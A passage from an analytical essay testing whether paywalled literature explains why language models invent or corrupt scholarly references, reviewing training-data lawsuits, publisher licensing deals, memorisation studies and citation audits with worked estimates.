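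The amounts are small by the standards of current training. SciLaD's filtered English papers total 68.7 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 14 to 36 trillion tokens that Langlais and colleagues report for leading documented models of 2025. At SciLaD's average of about 6,000 tokens per document, the 125 million journal works registered with Crossref would total around 750 billion tokens, or 2% to 5% of such a training run. This is a rough upper figure, since many of those works are short notices, but it suggests that size alone would not stop a developer from including the entire journal literature.

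### Full text that is not free

Court records, licensing deals and tests of language models all suggest that developers have trained on text that is not free, at least in the case of books. Many people assume the opposite, as premise 2 does. In June, the Open Access Tracking Project's *AI and Open Access* (2026) recorded a poster written to correct researchers who believe that a paywall protects their work from AI training.

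The most direct evidence comes from two American lawsuits involving shadow libraries, websites that distribute copyrighted books and articles without permission. *The Atlantic* reported in March 2025 that one of the largest, Library Genesis (LibGen), held over 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers, so it contains much of the literature that is out of reach according to the coverage explanation.

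In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta over its Llama models. According to the court's June 2025 ruling, Meta downloaded books from LibGen and other shadow libraries for training after efforts to license books had stalled. The judge ruled for Meta on fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying, largely because these authors had not shown that the models harmed the market for their books. Meta did not win by denying that it had used the books, and the ruling settles little about other authors' claims.

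In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also decided in June 2025, the judge found that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated books, at least five million of them from LibGen. He held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The company had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. Those books were never free to read online, but a website's paywall could not have kept them out of the training data.

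Book authors brought both cases, so the cases provide much less evidence about journal articles. Decker, a professor of strategy, wrote a post about open access and AI for The Scholarly Kitchen. One commenter had found at least half of their own articles in LibGen, the pirated collection that Meta used, and concluded that the articles were "therefore part of the training data". Meta may well have trained on them, but a listing in LibGen shows only that the company could have obtained them there.

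Developers have also paid for access. In May 2024, Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft that included an initial fee of $10 million. Later that year, Informa said it expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024. Wiley reported $23 million from one technology company for the right to train on academic and professional books, and expected another $21 million from a second deal. *Large Language Publishing*, a 2024 essay, describes the large publishers as ready to exploit their huge collections of vetted text as training data. These companies have not published lists of the works involved, so readers cannot tell whether a given article was included.

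Licences from 2024 could not have helped the models that Walters and Wilder tested in April 2023, but they could have widened the coverage of later models. The downloads began earlier, and Anthropic's copies from LibGen date from 2021.

### Testing whether a model has seen a paywalled book

OpenAI does not disclose its training data in detail, so *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested the company's models using 34 copyrighted books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that puts some passages online as free previews and keeps the rest behind a paywall.

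In the test, the model has to pick the original paragraph from a set of four, the other three being paraphrases. A model that trained on the book should choose correctly more often than one that did not. A model might also do well by recognising how human writing differs from a paraphrase, so the researchers compared the results for books published before the model's training cutoff with those for later books, which it cannot have trained on.

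They summarised the comparison with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen book from before the cutoff scores higher than a randomly chosen one from after it. A value of 50% means the test cannot separate the two groups, and 100% means it separates them perfectly.

| Model | Paywalled passages | Free passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Mini | About 50% | About 50% |

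GPT-3.5 Turbo showed little sign of having been trained on the paywalled passages and did slightly better on the free ones, which fits premise 2 quite well. GPT-4o did much better on the paywalled passages, which suggests that OpenAI trained it on text that was not free. The result for GPT-4o Mini helps to rule out the objection that the later books were harder simply because language and technology had changed. GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, so such a change should have affected its scores too. Its low score does not show that it was trained on different text, because a smaller model may retain too little to pass the test.

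The evidence is suggestive but limited. The sample is small, at 34 books, and consists of programming and technology manuals rather than scholarly monographs. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded the company whose books they tested, and has an interest in payment for training data. The researchers also acknowledge that some passages could have reached OpenAI when users pasted them into ChatGPT, which would still put paywalled text in the training data, but only in fragments.

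If the result is right, GPT-4o was trained on more paywalled text than GPT-3.5. Yet GPT-4o still fabricated and corrupted references in the 2025 experiment on mental-health topics. This is only weak evidence against the strongest form of the coverage explanation, because the experiment did not check whether the added text included the literature on those topics.

### What outsiders cannot establish

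Developers of closed models do not publish their training data, and the evidence above comes from lawsuits, company accounts and indirect tests. Nobody outside those companies can say what share of the journal literature any leading chatbot was trained on, in how much detail, or how often each work appeared in the data.

Proof that a developer had a text does not prove that a model trained on it. In the Anthropic ruling, the judge found that the company kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them. A developer may also filter out a text as low in quality, remove it as a duplicate, or use it for one model and not the next. Conversely, a company that never obtained an article may have trained on long quotations from it in reviews, theses and lecture notes.

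## Whether being in the training data is enough to be remembered

Premise 3 of the coverage explanation, that a model cannot know what it was not trained on, is true almost by definition. But blaming the paywall also depends on the unstated assumption that a model retains what it was trained on.

A fact, such as who wrote a given article, can be in one of four states. It may be absent from the training data. It may appear there so rarely that the model retains little of it. The model may have stored the fact but fail to produce it when asked. Or the model may recall it correctly. A user who gets a wrong list of authors cannot tell which of the first three applies, but the remedies differ.

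| State of the fact | What could help a closed-book model |
|---|---|
| Absent | Text that states it |
| Stated rarely | Many more statements of it, or a larger model |
| Stored but not recalled | A different prompt or further training, with no new facts |
| Recalled | Nothing needed |

### Recall rises with citations

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data, as Niimi did. They gave GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. None of the models could search. To choose the papers, the researchers took a random sample of ten million records from a 2019 catalogue and kept the 1.92 million that were English-language journal and conference papers. From these they drew up to 100 papers for each of 13 citation levels in each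 of eight fields, from medicine to mathematics.

Their error rate counts both wrong names and missing ones. Suppose a paper has four authors and the model lists four names, two of them right. The two lists together contain six different names, of which two are wrong and two are missing from the model's list, so the error rate is four in six, or 67%.

The error rate was above 98% in all three models for papers with two or fewer citations. It fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for papers with more than 4,096 citations. The share of names that were simply wrong, averaged over the three models, fell in the same way.

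| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | Names given that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98.1% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95.4% |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 93.2% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 85.5% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70.2% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 58.0% |
| More than 4,096 | About 0.01% | 23.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement is among highly cited papers, and only about 4% of the 1.92 million papers have more than 128 citations. When each citation level is weighted by its share of the papers, roughly 95% of the names are wrong on average.

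The pattern held for every model in every field, including when Zhong and colleagues controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors. With those controls, each doubling of citations cut the odds of error (the ratio of wrong to right) by about a third. But citations are far from the only influence. The rank correlation between citations and error, which would be −1 if more citations always meant less error, ranged from −0.23 for GPT-4o in materials science to −0.55 for the other two models in computer science.

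The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to decline, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge may overstate how often a deployed assistant would invent authors. The 98% therefore measures how often the models could not name who wrote an obscure paper, rather than how often a chatbot would volunteer false names.

Niimi found a similar pattern in the test described earlier, in which GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself and could leave fields empty. For the references that matched a real paper, Niimi scored how close the generated record was to the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in the paper's citation count.

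Niimi derives two thresholds from these scores. At around 90 citations, the model starts to shift from assembling plausible records to recalling real ones, and from about 1,200 it reproduces records almost word for word. Both thresholds are uncertain because they come from one model and one field, and the upper one is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect records. Several corrupted references are to papers with well over 1,200 citations. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal, year and pages for the article by Lewis and colleagues, which had over 12,000.

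*Dreaming Up Authors* also makes the upper threshold of 1,200 citations look optimistic. GPT-4o's error rate was still about 73% for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations. The difference is probably because Zhong and colleagues assigned papers at random, whereas a model that picks its own examples will tend to pick those it can complete. So perfect recall may become possible in computer science at roughly 1,200 citations, but recall is still unreliable at that level.

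### Some parts of a record stick before others

A model can get some parts of a reference right and others wrong. Niimi checked seven fields in each of the 68 corrupted references. Titles and first authors began to improve in accuracy at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count.

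Niimi again attributes the difference to how often each detail appears in the corpus. People mention a title and first author in blog posts, course pages and running text, but they give the volume and pages only in reference lists. Niimi suggests that the model generally estimates the year from when research on the topic was active, rather than recalling the paper's date.

Author lists show the same effect. Zhong and colleagues reported that, among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5% of the time. Many citation styles cut long lists to the first few names, so the tenth author presumably appears in the training data less often than the first.

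For papers with a single author, the models also gave too many names, 2.5 on average, of which 2.3 were wrong, and they gave more names in medicine, where large teams are normal, than in mathematics. They seem to have learned what a typical author list looks like in each field and to have produced one whether or not they knew the names.

A model can confuse papers that appear often in its training data if their records are similar. GPT-4.1 recommended "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" by Ian Goodfellow and others, dated 2023. Goodfellow's team published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. Niimi thinks the model merged them, and calls this memory interference. The 2020 article had 19,612 citations, so too few mentions cannot explain the error. Adding more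 literature to the training data might even make such errors more common, since it would add more papers with nearly identical titles.

### Rare or absent

Citation counts cannot distinguish facts that appear rarely in the training data from facts that never appear. That requires searching the data itself. Zhong and colleagues searched two open training sets for 6,048 papers. One set was used to train OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The other, RedPajama, is a public imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model. For each paper, the researchers counted passages containing both the title and the first author's name.

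Papers with up to two citations averaged 0.02 matches in each set. Those with more than 4,096 averaged 661 in the OLMo data and 85 in RedPajama. But the search missed a great deal, so the low counts are not clear evidence that the obscure papers are absent. The median number of matches was zero at every citation level up to 4,096 in both sets, and it is hard to believe that most papers with 3,000 citations never appear in trillions of tokens of text.

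The search found only exact matches, including capitalisation. When the researchers capitalised every word of the titles, the average count for the most-cited papers in the OLMo data fell from 661 to 18. A query with an author's full first name, such as "Ashish Vaswani", would also miss every reference list that prints "Vaswani, A.". Zhong and colleagues call the counts unreliable and use citations instead.

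Their other check, counting Google results for each title and author list, has a similar weakness. After they removed the highest fifth of the counts at each citation level, the average stayed at about three results up to 128 citations and rose only beyond that. Citations are therefore a reasonable guide to how often prominent papers appear in the corpus, but there is little evidence that this holds for the 96% of papers with 128 citations or fewer.

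Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) introduced *HALOGEN*, a benchmark of invented content in nine kinds of task. They searched training text for the correct fact behind a model's error, and distinguished errors where the text contained the correct fact, the false one, or neither.

One case study by Ravichander and colleagues concerned where US senators went to college. For the Llama models, the correct answer was commonly present in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers treat as a likely source of those models' training data, so missing data was not the problem. With invented software packages, between 38% and 72% of the false names appeared in the training text, depending on the model, often as the name of a function or of a file in someone's own project. The models had seen these names but misapplied them.

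*HALOGEN* also measured how often models invent references, but did not trace those references to training data. Ravichander and colleagues asked 14 models for references to support claims that were mostly false, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. GPT-4 gave references for 48% of the prompts, and 33% of the titles had no match in Semantic Scholar. For the other models, 56% to 78% of the titles had no match. These rates are likely to be higher than for ordinary requests, because real support for a false claim may not exist.

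The same method would suit corrupted references, or questions with one right answer such as those in *Dreaming Up Authors*. It would be hard to apply to fabricated references, because a work that does not exist has no correct record to find. The senator results show that a model can get a fact wrong even though its training data probably contain it, but they don't measure how often that happens with scholarly works.

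### Stored, or only guessable?

Zhong and colleagues argue that in most of the failures in their test, the facts were stored but not recalled. Their evidence is a multiple-choice version of the test, in which GPT-4o saw each paper's title and year and had to pick the true author list from four of equal length.

The researchers corrected GPT-4o's scores for luck, so that 0% means it did no better than random guessing and 100% means every answer was right. For papers with up to two citations, the corrected score was 79%, although GPT-4o had recalled almost none of their authors unaided. It picked the right author team for 94% of the 8,342 papers where its unaided error rate was above 50%.

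The false lists were random names from the same field, so a model could pick the right list without remembering the paper. For an obscure paper on rice farming in northern Japan, one list might have four Japanese names, while each of the others mixes Brazilian, German and Indian ones. Someone who had never seen the paper could choose correctly. A model might also know that one of the people listed works on rice, without having stored anything about this paper.

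In one of two harder versions of the test reported in the study's appendix, each false list was the true list with one name replaced by that of someone else in the field. The corrected score for the least-cited papers barely changed, at 78%, which Zhong and colleagues take as evidence that the result is robust.

But this version may have introduced a new clue. Suppose the true authors are A, B, C and D, and the false lists are XBCD, AYCD and ABZD. Every true author appears in at least three of the four lists, while each outsider appears in only one. A model could find the answer without knowing anything about the paper by choosing the list whose names appear most often across the four. This works only if the researchers replaced a different position in each false list. They say they chose the author to replace at random, so this may or may not have happened.

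In the other version, they kept the first author and replaced one of the other authors with a real collaborator of the first, so that every list was a plausible team. The corrected score for the least-cited papers fell to 53%, so about a third of the original result had depended on easier clues. Other clues may remain, because a collaborator may work on a different topic from the one in the title, and repeated names could still reveal the answer for papers with three or more authors.

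A better control would use papers published after GPT-4o's training cutoff. The model cannot have stored who wrote them, so any score above chance would measure what it can guess from names and topics. The test of O'Reilly's paywalled books used later books this way. *Dreaming Up Authors* has no such comparison because all its papers date from 2019 or earlier.

For rarely cited papers, then, it is unproven that the model has stored the authors' names. The claim is more convincing for papers with 129 to 256 citations, because their records appear in well over a hundred reference lists and the model could plausibly have stored them. On these papers, GPT-4o scored 79% even when the alternatives were real collaborators, but only 7.5% when it had to produce the names itself.

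In simpler settings, language models can store facts without being able to recall them when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of invented people, in the part of *Physics of Language Models* on storing and extracting knowledge. When the training text gave each biography in only one wording, the models could reproduce it but failed almost completely at answering questions about it. Giving the same facts in several wordings largely solved the problem. A paper's bibliographic record appears in one setting when the paper is published, and citations repeat it in many others.

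Zhong and colleagues also examined the hidden states of two models with public parameters, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Hidden states are lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text and uses to derive the probabilities of the next token. The researchers fitted a simple formula to predict a paper's citation count from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had produced any name. On papers not used for the fitting, the formula explained about 60% of the variation in citations (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for a formula using only the wording of the title.

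So both models contain some information about a paper's prominence beyond what can be inferred from its title. This is evidence of familiarity with the paper, but not that the models store its authors' names. Qwen's error rate was still 84% on the tenth of papers predicted from its hidden states to be most prominent.

In a further experiment, the researchers altered the hidden states while each model answered questions about 50 papers that it usually got right. Pushing the states away from the pattern typical of correct answers raised the error rate from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Random changes of the same size raised it less, to at most 48% in Qwen and 52% in Mistral. Pushing the states toward the pattern did not make the models name the correct authors for papers they had got wrong. This would be expected if the names were missing from the models, but such a crude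 intervention could also fail for other reasons.

If GPT-4o has stored the authors' names, the coverage explanation fails for those papers, because the model already has the information. If it was guessing from clues, records of those papers may be rare or absent in the training data, and more text might help. How much would depend on how many mentions a model needs to remember a paper.

### Why one mention is seldom enough

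During pretraining, each passage changes the model's parameters slightly, making its tokens more likely in that context. Billions of other passages change the parameters too, many of them in other directions. If a record appears only once, its small change is rarely enough to make "iso-value curves" more likely than a common phrase such as "customer data" after "RFM and CLV: Using". If the record keeps recurring, the same change is repeated until the record's own wording becomes the most likely continuation.

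In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without some of these documents, it did worse on the related questions, which is evidence that the documents themselves affected accuracy, not just the popularity of the topic.

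Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made less than half as many errors as GPT-4o on the most-cited papers, but both were wrong almost every time on the least-cited ones.

A model might also lack the capacity to store everything in its training data. In a 2024 companion study, again using synthetic facts and fairly small models, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Models reached that rate when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and stored about half as much when each fact appeared 100 times.

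The following assumptions give a rough idea of what it would take to memorise the bibliographic record of nearly every scholarly work.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of works | 200 million, slightly more than Crossref has registered |
| Information in each record | 300 bits: about 150 for the title, 100 for the authors, and 50 for the journal, year, volume and pages |
| Storage rate | 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures |
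| Length of a reference | 50 tokens |

The records would contain 60 billion bits, which would fill 30 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. That is a lot of capacity to use for references, but DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the largest models could store the records.

Repetition is the harder requirement. Stating every record once takes 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a large training run. Stating each one 1,000 times takes 10 trillion tokens, while the leading documented runs of 2025 used 14 to 36 trillion in total. Stating each one 100 times would take only 1 trillion tokens, but at the lower storage rate the records would need 60 billion parameters. Ordinary scholarly text repeats records far fewer than 100 times. In SciLaD, the collection of open publications described earlier, the average cited work had about 14 mentions.

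The example is only a guide to scale. Real records share authors and journals, which makes them easier to store, but unrelated text in the training data can make rare facts harder to retain. A model can also learn a single record in fewer than 1,000 exposures, which is the number it took to fill the models to capacity. Larger models generally memorise text after fewer repetitions.

### What paywalled full text would add

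In the thought experiment described earlier, a developer adds every paywalled article, along with its reference list. This adds very few mentions of most papers, because few works cite them. A paper with two citations would be mentioned three times in a complete collection of scholarly text, once in the paper itself and once in each work that cites it. More than a third of the 1.92 million papers in Zhong and colleagues' catalogue have two citations or fewer. About 89% have 64 or fewer, which is below even the lower of Niimi's thresholds. The only way to repeat these records more often is to use other sources, such as library catalogues and Crossref's files, which are not behind paywalls.

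Most of the new mentions would go to works that are already well known. The 11% of papers with more than 64 citations receive roughly two-thirds of all citations in the catalogue, if each paper is counted at the midpoint of its citation level.

The relation between citations and error gives a rough estimate of how much training on closed articles would help. Between 66% and 75% of articles in each broad field are closed, so a developer who had trained on every open article and no closed ones could at most quadruple the amount of scholarly text by adding the rest. If mentions of every paper grew in proportion, they would double twice, and each doubling would cut the odds of a wrong name by about a third.

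| Citations | Wrong names now | Estimate with all closed articles added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 98% | 96% |
| 33–64 | 93% | 85% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 58% | 37% |
| Average, weighted by number of papers | About 95% | About 90% |

This estimate is probably generous. It assumes that the developer had no closed text, which is doubtful. It also attributes the whole effect of prominence to mentions in papers, although prominent works gain from blogs, textbooks and web pages too. Even on this estimate, papers that models already know comparatively well would benefit most, and an ordinary paper's authors would remain almost as hard to recall as before.

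Full text might matter more for findings and quotations, since much of that content appears nowhere else. An article's main result may recur in its abstract, in reviews and in later papers, but a secondary result or a sentence from the discussion often appears only in the article itself. If the article were added to the training data, that sentence would appear there only once, and a model asked to quote it without access to the article would still very likely have to make something up.

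## Whether models invent more where the literature is paywalled

If paywalls are why models invent academic content, models should invent more in fields and on topics where most of the literature is paywalled. This is hard to test directly because a work that doesn't exist is neither open nor paywalled. Researchers can only compare rates of invention between bodies of literature, or check whether the real works that models cite are paywalled. M. Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, did both in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the study that comes closest to a direct test.

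### Naser's audit of ten models

Naser asked ten models from six developers, without search tools, for papers on 101 topics in four fields. One prompt was for the most important papers on a topic, and another was for the most significant advances of 2020–2025. A program searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for each of the 69,557 references and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted references scoring 80 or more as confirmed and, in the headline rates, counted all others as hallucinated.

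By that measure, 41.7% of the references failed. The failure rate ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The field with the lowest rate was AI and language technology (26.6%), followed by biomedicine (39.4%), climate and environmental science (41.8%) and structural engineering (50.1%).

Naser points out that AI research is widely available on arXiv and technical blogs, whereas structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. This fits the coverage explanation. But Naser adds that those journals have smaller readerships and leave fewer traces online, which would make their papers rarer in training data even if every engineering journal were free. The AI list also has more famous topics, including transformer architectures and chain-of-thought reasoning, while the engineering list includes post-tensioned timber connections.

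All ten models failed more often when asked for recent advances than when asked for the most important papers, with overall failure rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. If access were the main influence, requests for recent work should have had the lower rate, because recent papers are more often open than older ones. But recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, and some appeared after the models' training cutoffs. If their openness helped, it did not help enough to offset these disadvantages.

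### Near matches and supplied lists

The headline rates overstate how many works the models made up. Of the failed references, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79 points. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of these near matches, and it judged 71 to be real. So most near matches are either garbled references to real works or correct references that the program scored too low. Without the near matches, 12,089 references remain unmatched, or 17.4%, and the range narrows to between 9.3% for GPT-5-mini and 23.8% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

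The same check found that 8 of 75 references with even lower scores were real too. Correcting for both kinds of mistake leaves the overall rate at about 17%. However, the checker was itself a language model, and in Tay's example, ChatGPT with search confirmed a paper that did not exist.

Naser does not give field rates at the looser threshold, so it is unknown whether the fields would stay in the same order. The last column below shows the result if near matches made up the same share of failures in every field.

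| Field | Failed at 80 points | Estimate without near matches |
|---|---|---|
| AI and language technology | 26.6% | 11% |
| Biomedicine | 39.4% | 16% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% | 17% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% | 21% |

The order stays the same under this assumption, but the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from about 24 points to 10. If instead near matches were 12% of all AI references and 35% of all engineering ones, both fields would be at about 15%. The databases may also favour some fields, since Naser included Semantic Scholar partly for its coverage of computer science and biomedicine. A real engineering paper missing from all three databases would count as invented.

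A more serious problem is that many of the references probably did not come from the models' memory. In one part of the audit, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers on each topic and told them to select five. The 69,557 references come from all 15,150 responses, so they seem to include these selections. Naser does not report how many responses involved such a list, but the paper's other figures allow an estimate.

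| Responses per model | Number |
|---|---|
| All responses | 1,515 |
| Explanations without references, as a control | 303 |
| References from memory (101 topics × 2 prompts × 3 repeats) | 606 |
| Remainder, presumably selections from a list | 606 |

At five papers each, the selections would come to 3,030 references per model, or 44% of the total. This would explain why the rates for recent and important papers are both higher than the overall rate, which would be impossible if those two prompts had produced all the references. The models may also have invented more from memory than the corrected rate suggests. If every selection matched a real paper, about 31% of the remaining references had no match.

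The selections would also distort the comparison between models. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references, so up to 85% of them could be selections, compared with 44% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini's low failure rate may mostly reflect how few references it gave from memory. GPT-5-nano produced even fewer references overall, and the titles these two models cited overlapped far more than those of any other pair, as expected if both had mostly chosen from the same lists.

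In Naser's control, the models were not asked for references and were told not to cite anything. Naser reports that none produced a reference in 3,030 responses, and concludes that asking for references causes models to invent them. The instruction not to cite makes the control less informative about whether that is true.

### What the open-access share can show

Depending on the model, 77.3% to 91.8% of confirmed references were to open-access works. Naser compares this with a typical open-access share of 50% to 55% in the published literature, and the gap would be larger with the OpenAlex figures given earlier. The models with the lowest failure rates also tended to have the highest open-access shares. These results are consistent with models knowing the open literature and inventing the rest, but they don't establish it.

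But these shares describe only the real works that the models named. The audit does not record which closed papers the models could have named but did not, so it cannot show whether a paywall makes a paper harder to recall.

Fame alone could produce the gap. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 papers, 100 are famous and 900 are obscure. Most of the famous papers are open, and slightly under half of the obscure ones are. A model recalls 90% of the famous papers and 10% of the obscure ones, whether or not they are open. It therefore recalls a larger share of the open papers than of the paywalled ones.

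| Papers | Total | Open | Recalled | Open and recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| Obscure | 900 | 405 | 90 | 40.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 485 (48.5%) | 180 | 112.5 (62.5%) |

Open-access papers make up 48.5% of the field but 62.5% of the papers the model recalls, even though access has no effect on recall. This is because famous papers, 80% of which are open access, make up a tenth of the field but half of the papers recalled. If a model recalled only famous papers, 80% of the papers it recalled would be open access, which is within the range that Naser found.

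A real effect of paywalls would also raise the share. If the model recalled only 5% of the closed obscure papers, and everything else stayed the same, the share would be about 72%. So fame and paywalls together could produce a share of 72%, even though fame alone could produce a share of 80%.

The confirmed references in Naser's study were cited far more than is typical in their fields. Their median was between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while Naser puts the medians for the four fields at between 50 and 100. Open papers also tend to be cited more than closed ones, which Naser calls well documented.

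The mix of fields could also raise the open-access share. AI references failed least often, and many AI papers are free on arXiv, so the confirmed references contain more open papers than an equal mix of fields would. The supplied lists could raise it too. If most of the listed papers were open, the models that relied most on the lists would have both the lowest failure rates and the highest open-access shares. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano have open-access shares of 91.8% and 90.0%, and no other model exceeds 86.5%.

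### Topics with more and less research

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, chosen because they differ in public awareness and in the amount of research on them. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on major depressive disorder, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The researchers suggest that less familiar topics are rarer in the training data and often lack good content in the public domain, but they did not measure access to the literature.

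Researchers probably publish on all three disorders in much the same psychiatry and psychology journals, so large differences in access seem unlikely. The amount of research is a more plausible explanation. More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder. Still, each percentage comes from only two reviews, and narrower topics did not always have more fabrication. Fabrication was higher in the reviews of digital treatments than in the general reviews for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%) but lower for body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%).

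Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested the effect of the amount of research on a larger scale. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, whose literatures range from fewer than 50 works in OpenAlex to millions, and scored the accuracy of each bibliographic record. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

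Here P is the number of parameters in the model and S is the number of works on the topic. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and the number of works together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler linear version, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08.

The count of works includes both open and closed ones, which allows a rough estimate of how much access could matter. If adding all the closed works quadrupled the text on each topic, as in the earlier estimate for authors' names, the score would rise by about 0.05 (0.6 × 0.08, since a fourfold increase is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale). This assumes that a larger literature affects the score only by providing more text, but a large topic also gives a model more famous papers to choose from.

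The study cannot show whether closed works contribute to recall. The open share of the literature varies only from about a quarter to a third across broad fields, while the topics differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands or more, so a count of open works alone would probably have predicted the scores almost as well.

### Disciplines and countries

*Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's references on five topics in the natural sciences and five in the humanities. According to Linardon and colleagues' summary, the model fabricated 27.3% of references in the sciences and 23.4% in the humanities, not a meaningful difference. But it gave false DOIs far more often in the humanities (89.4%) than in the sciences (61.8%).

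Naser reports that models hallucinate over 80% of references for lower-income countries, but mistakenly attributes this finding to Mugaanyi and colleagues. It comes from *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025), for which researchers at Keimyung University in South Korea asked four models for references, each with a valid DOI, on how people in ten countries seek and use information. For India and Bangladesh, over 80% of the DOIs did not exist in Crossref, compared with roughly half for the United Kingdom and South Korea.

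The researchers checked only the DOIs, not the titles or authors. They note that many journals in poorer countries have trouble registering DOIs, and cite a finding that 45% of the references in a Kenyan eye-health journal had none. A model that correctly recalled an article without a DOI would still have had to invent one to follow the instructions. The study also did not test whether research on these countries is more often paywalled. False DOIs were more strongly associated with the choice of model than with a country's income.

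The wording of a request can also affect how often models invent content, even though it doesn't change which papers are paywalled. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* compares 36 academic-style documents from four AI systems. Documents written under stricter citation demands contained more invalid references, while those written without such demands more often contained unsupported claims.

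### Two direct comparisons of access

Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, compared open and closed papers directly, but on a different task. They gave models the titles and abstracts that human reviewers had screened for two systematic reviews, and checked whether the models picked the papers included in each review. GPT-5-mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, working as a pair, found all 63 of the mostly open papers in a review on digital monitoring in mental health. For a review on early signs of psychosis, the pair missed 30 of the 55 closed papers and only 2 of the 16 open ones.

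Godhwani and Benrimoh suggest that the models were less likely to have seen the closed papers in training. But the models were given the abstracts, so they did not have to remember anything, and their errors were omissions rather than inventions. The age of the papers may explain much of the difference. The pair of models missed 25 of the 47 papers from before 2010 and 7 of the 24 later ones. The oldest papers also had much shorter abstracts, which gave the models less information.

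The access labels were also unreliable. Godhwani and Benrimoh's software classed 12 papers in the first review as closed, but when they searched manually, they found free copies of 8. They did not systematically repeat this search for the psychosis review.

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* They asked two coding agents that can operate a web browser to find articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. A published review had already identified 102 such articles. Each agent ran twice with the same prompt, once without a university library login and once with one. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of the articles without the login and 82 with it, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 without it and 79 with it.

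Access therefore made a large difference to what the agents could find. But this was a search task that counted missed articles, so it doesn't show what a model invents when it answers from memory. Websites can also block software from papers that people can read for free. The American Meteorological Society makes its journal articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and the agent found none of the society's 11 articles without the login.

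### The missing test

A researcher could make a similar comparison for closed-book answers by asking a model about pairs of real papers, one open and one paywalled, from the same field and year and with about the same number of citations. No such test seems to have been published, though one may have been missed because the literature is growing so fast.

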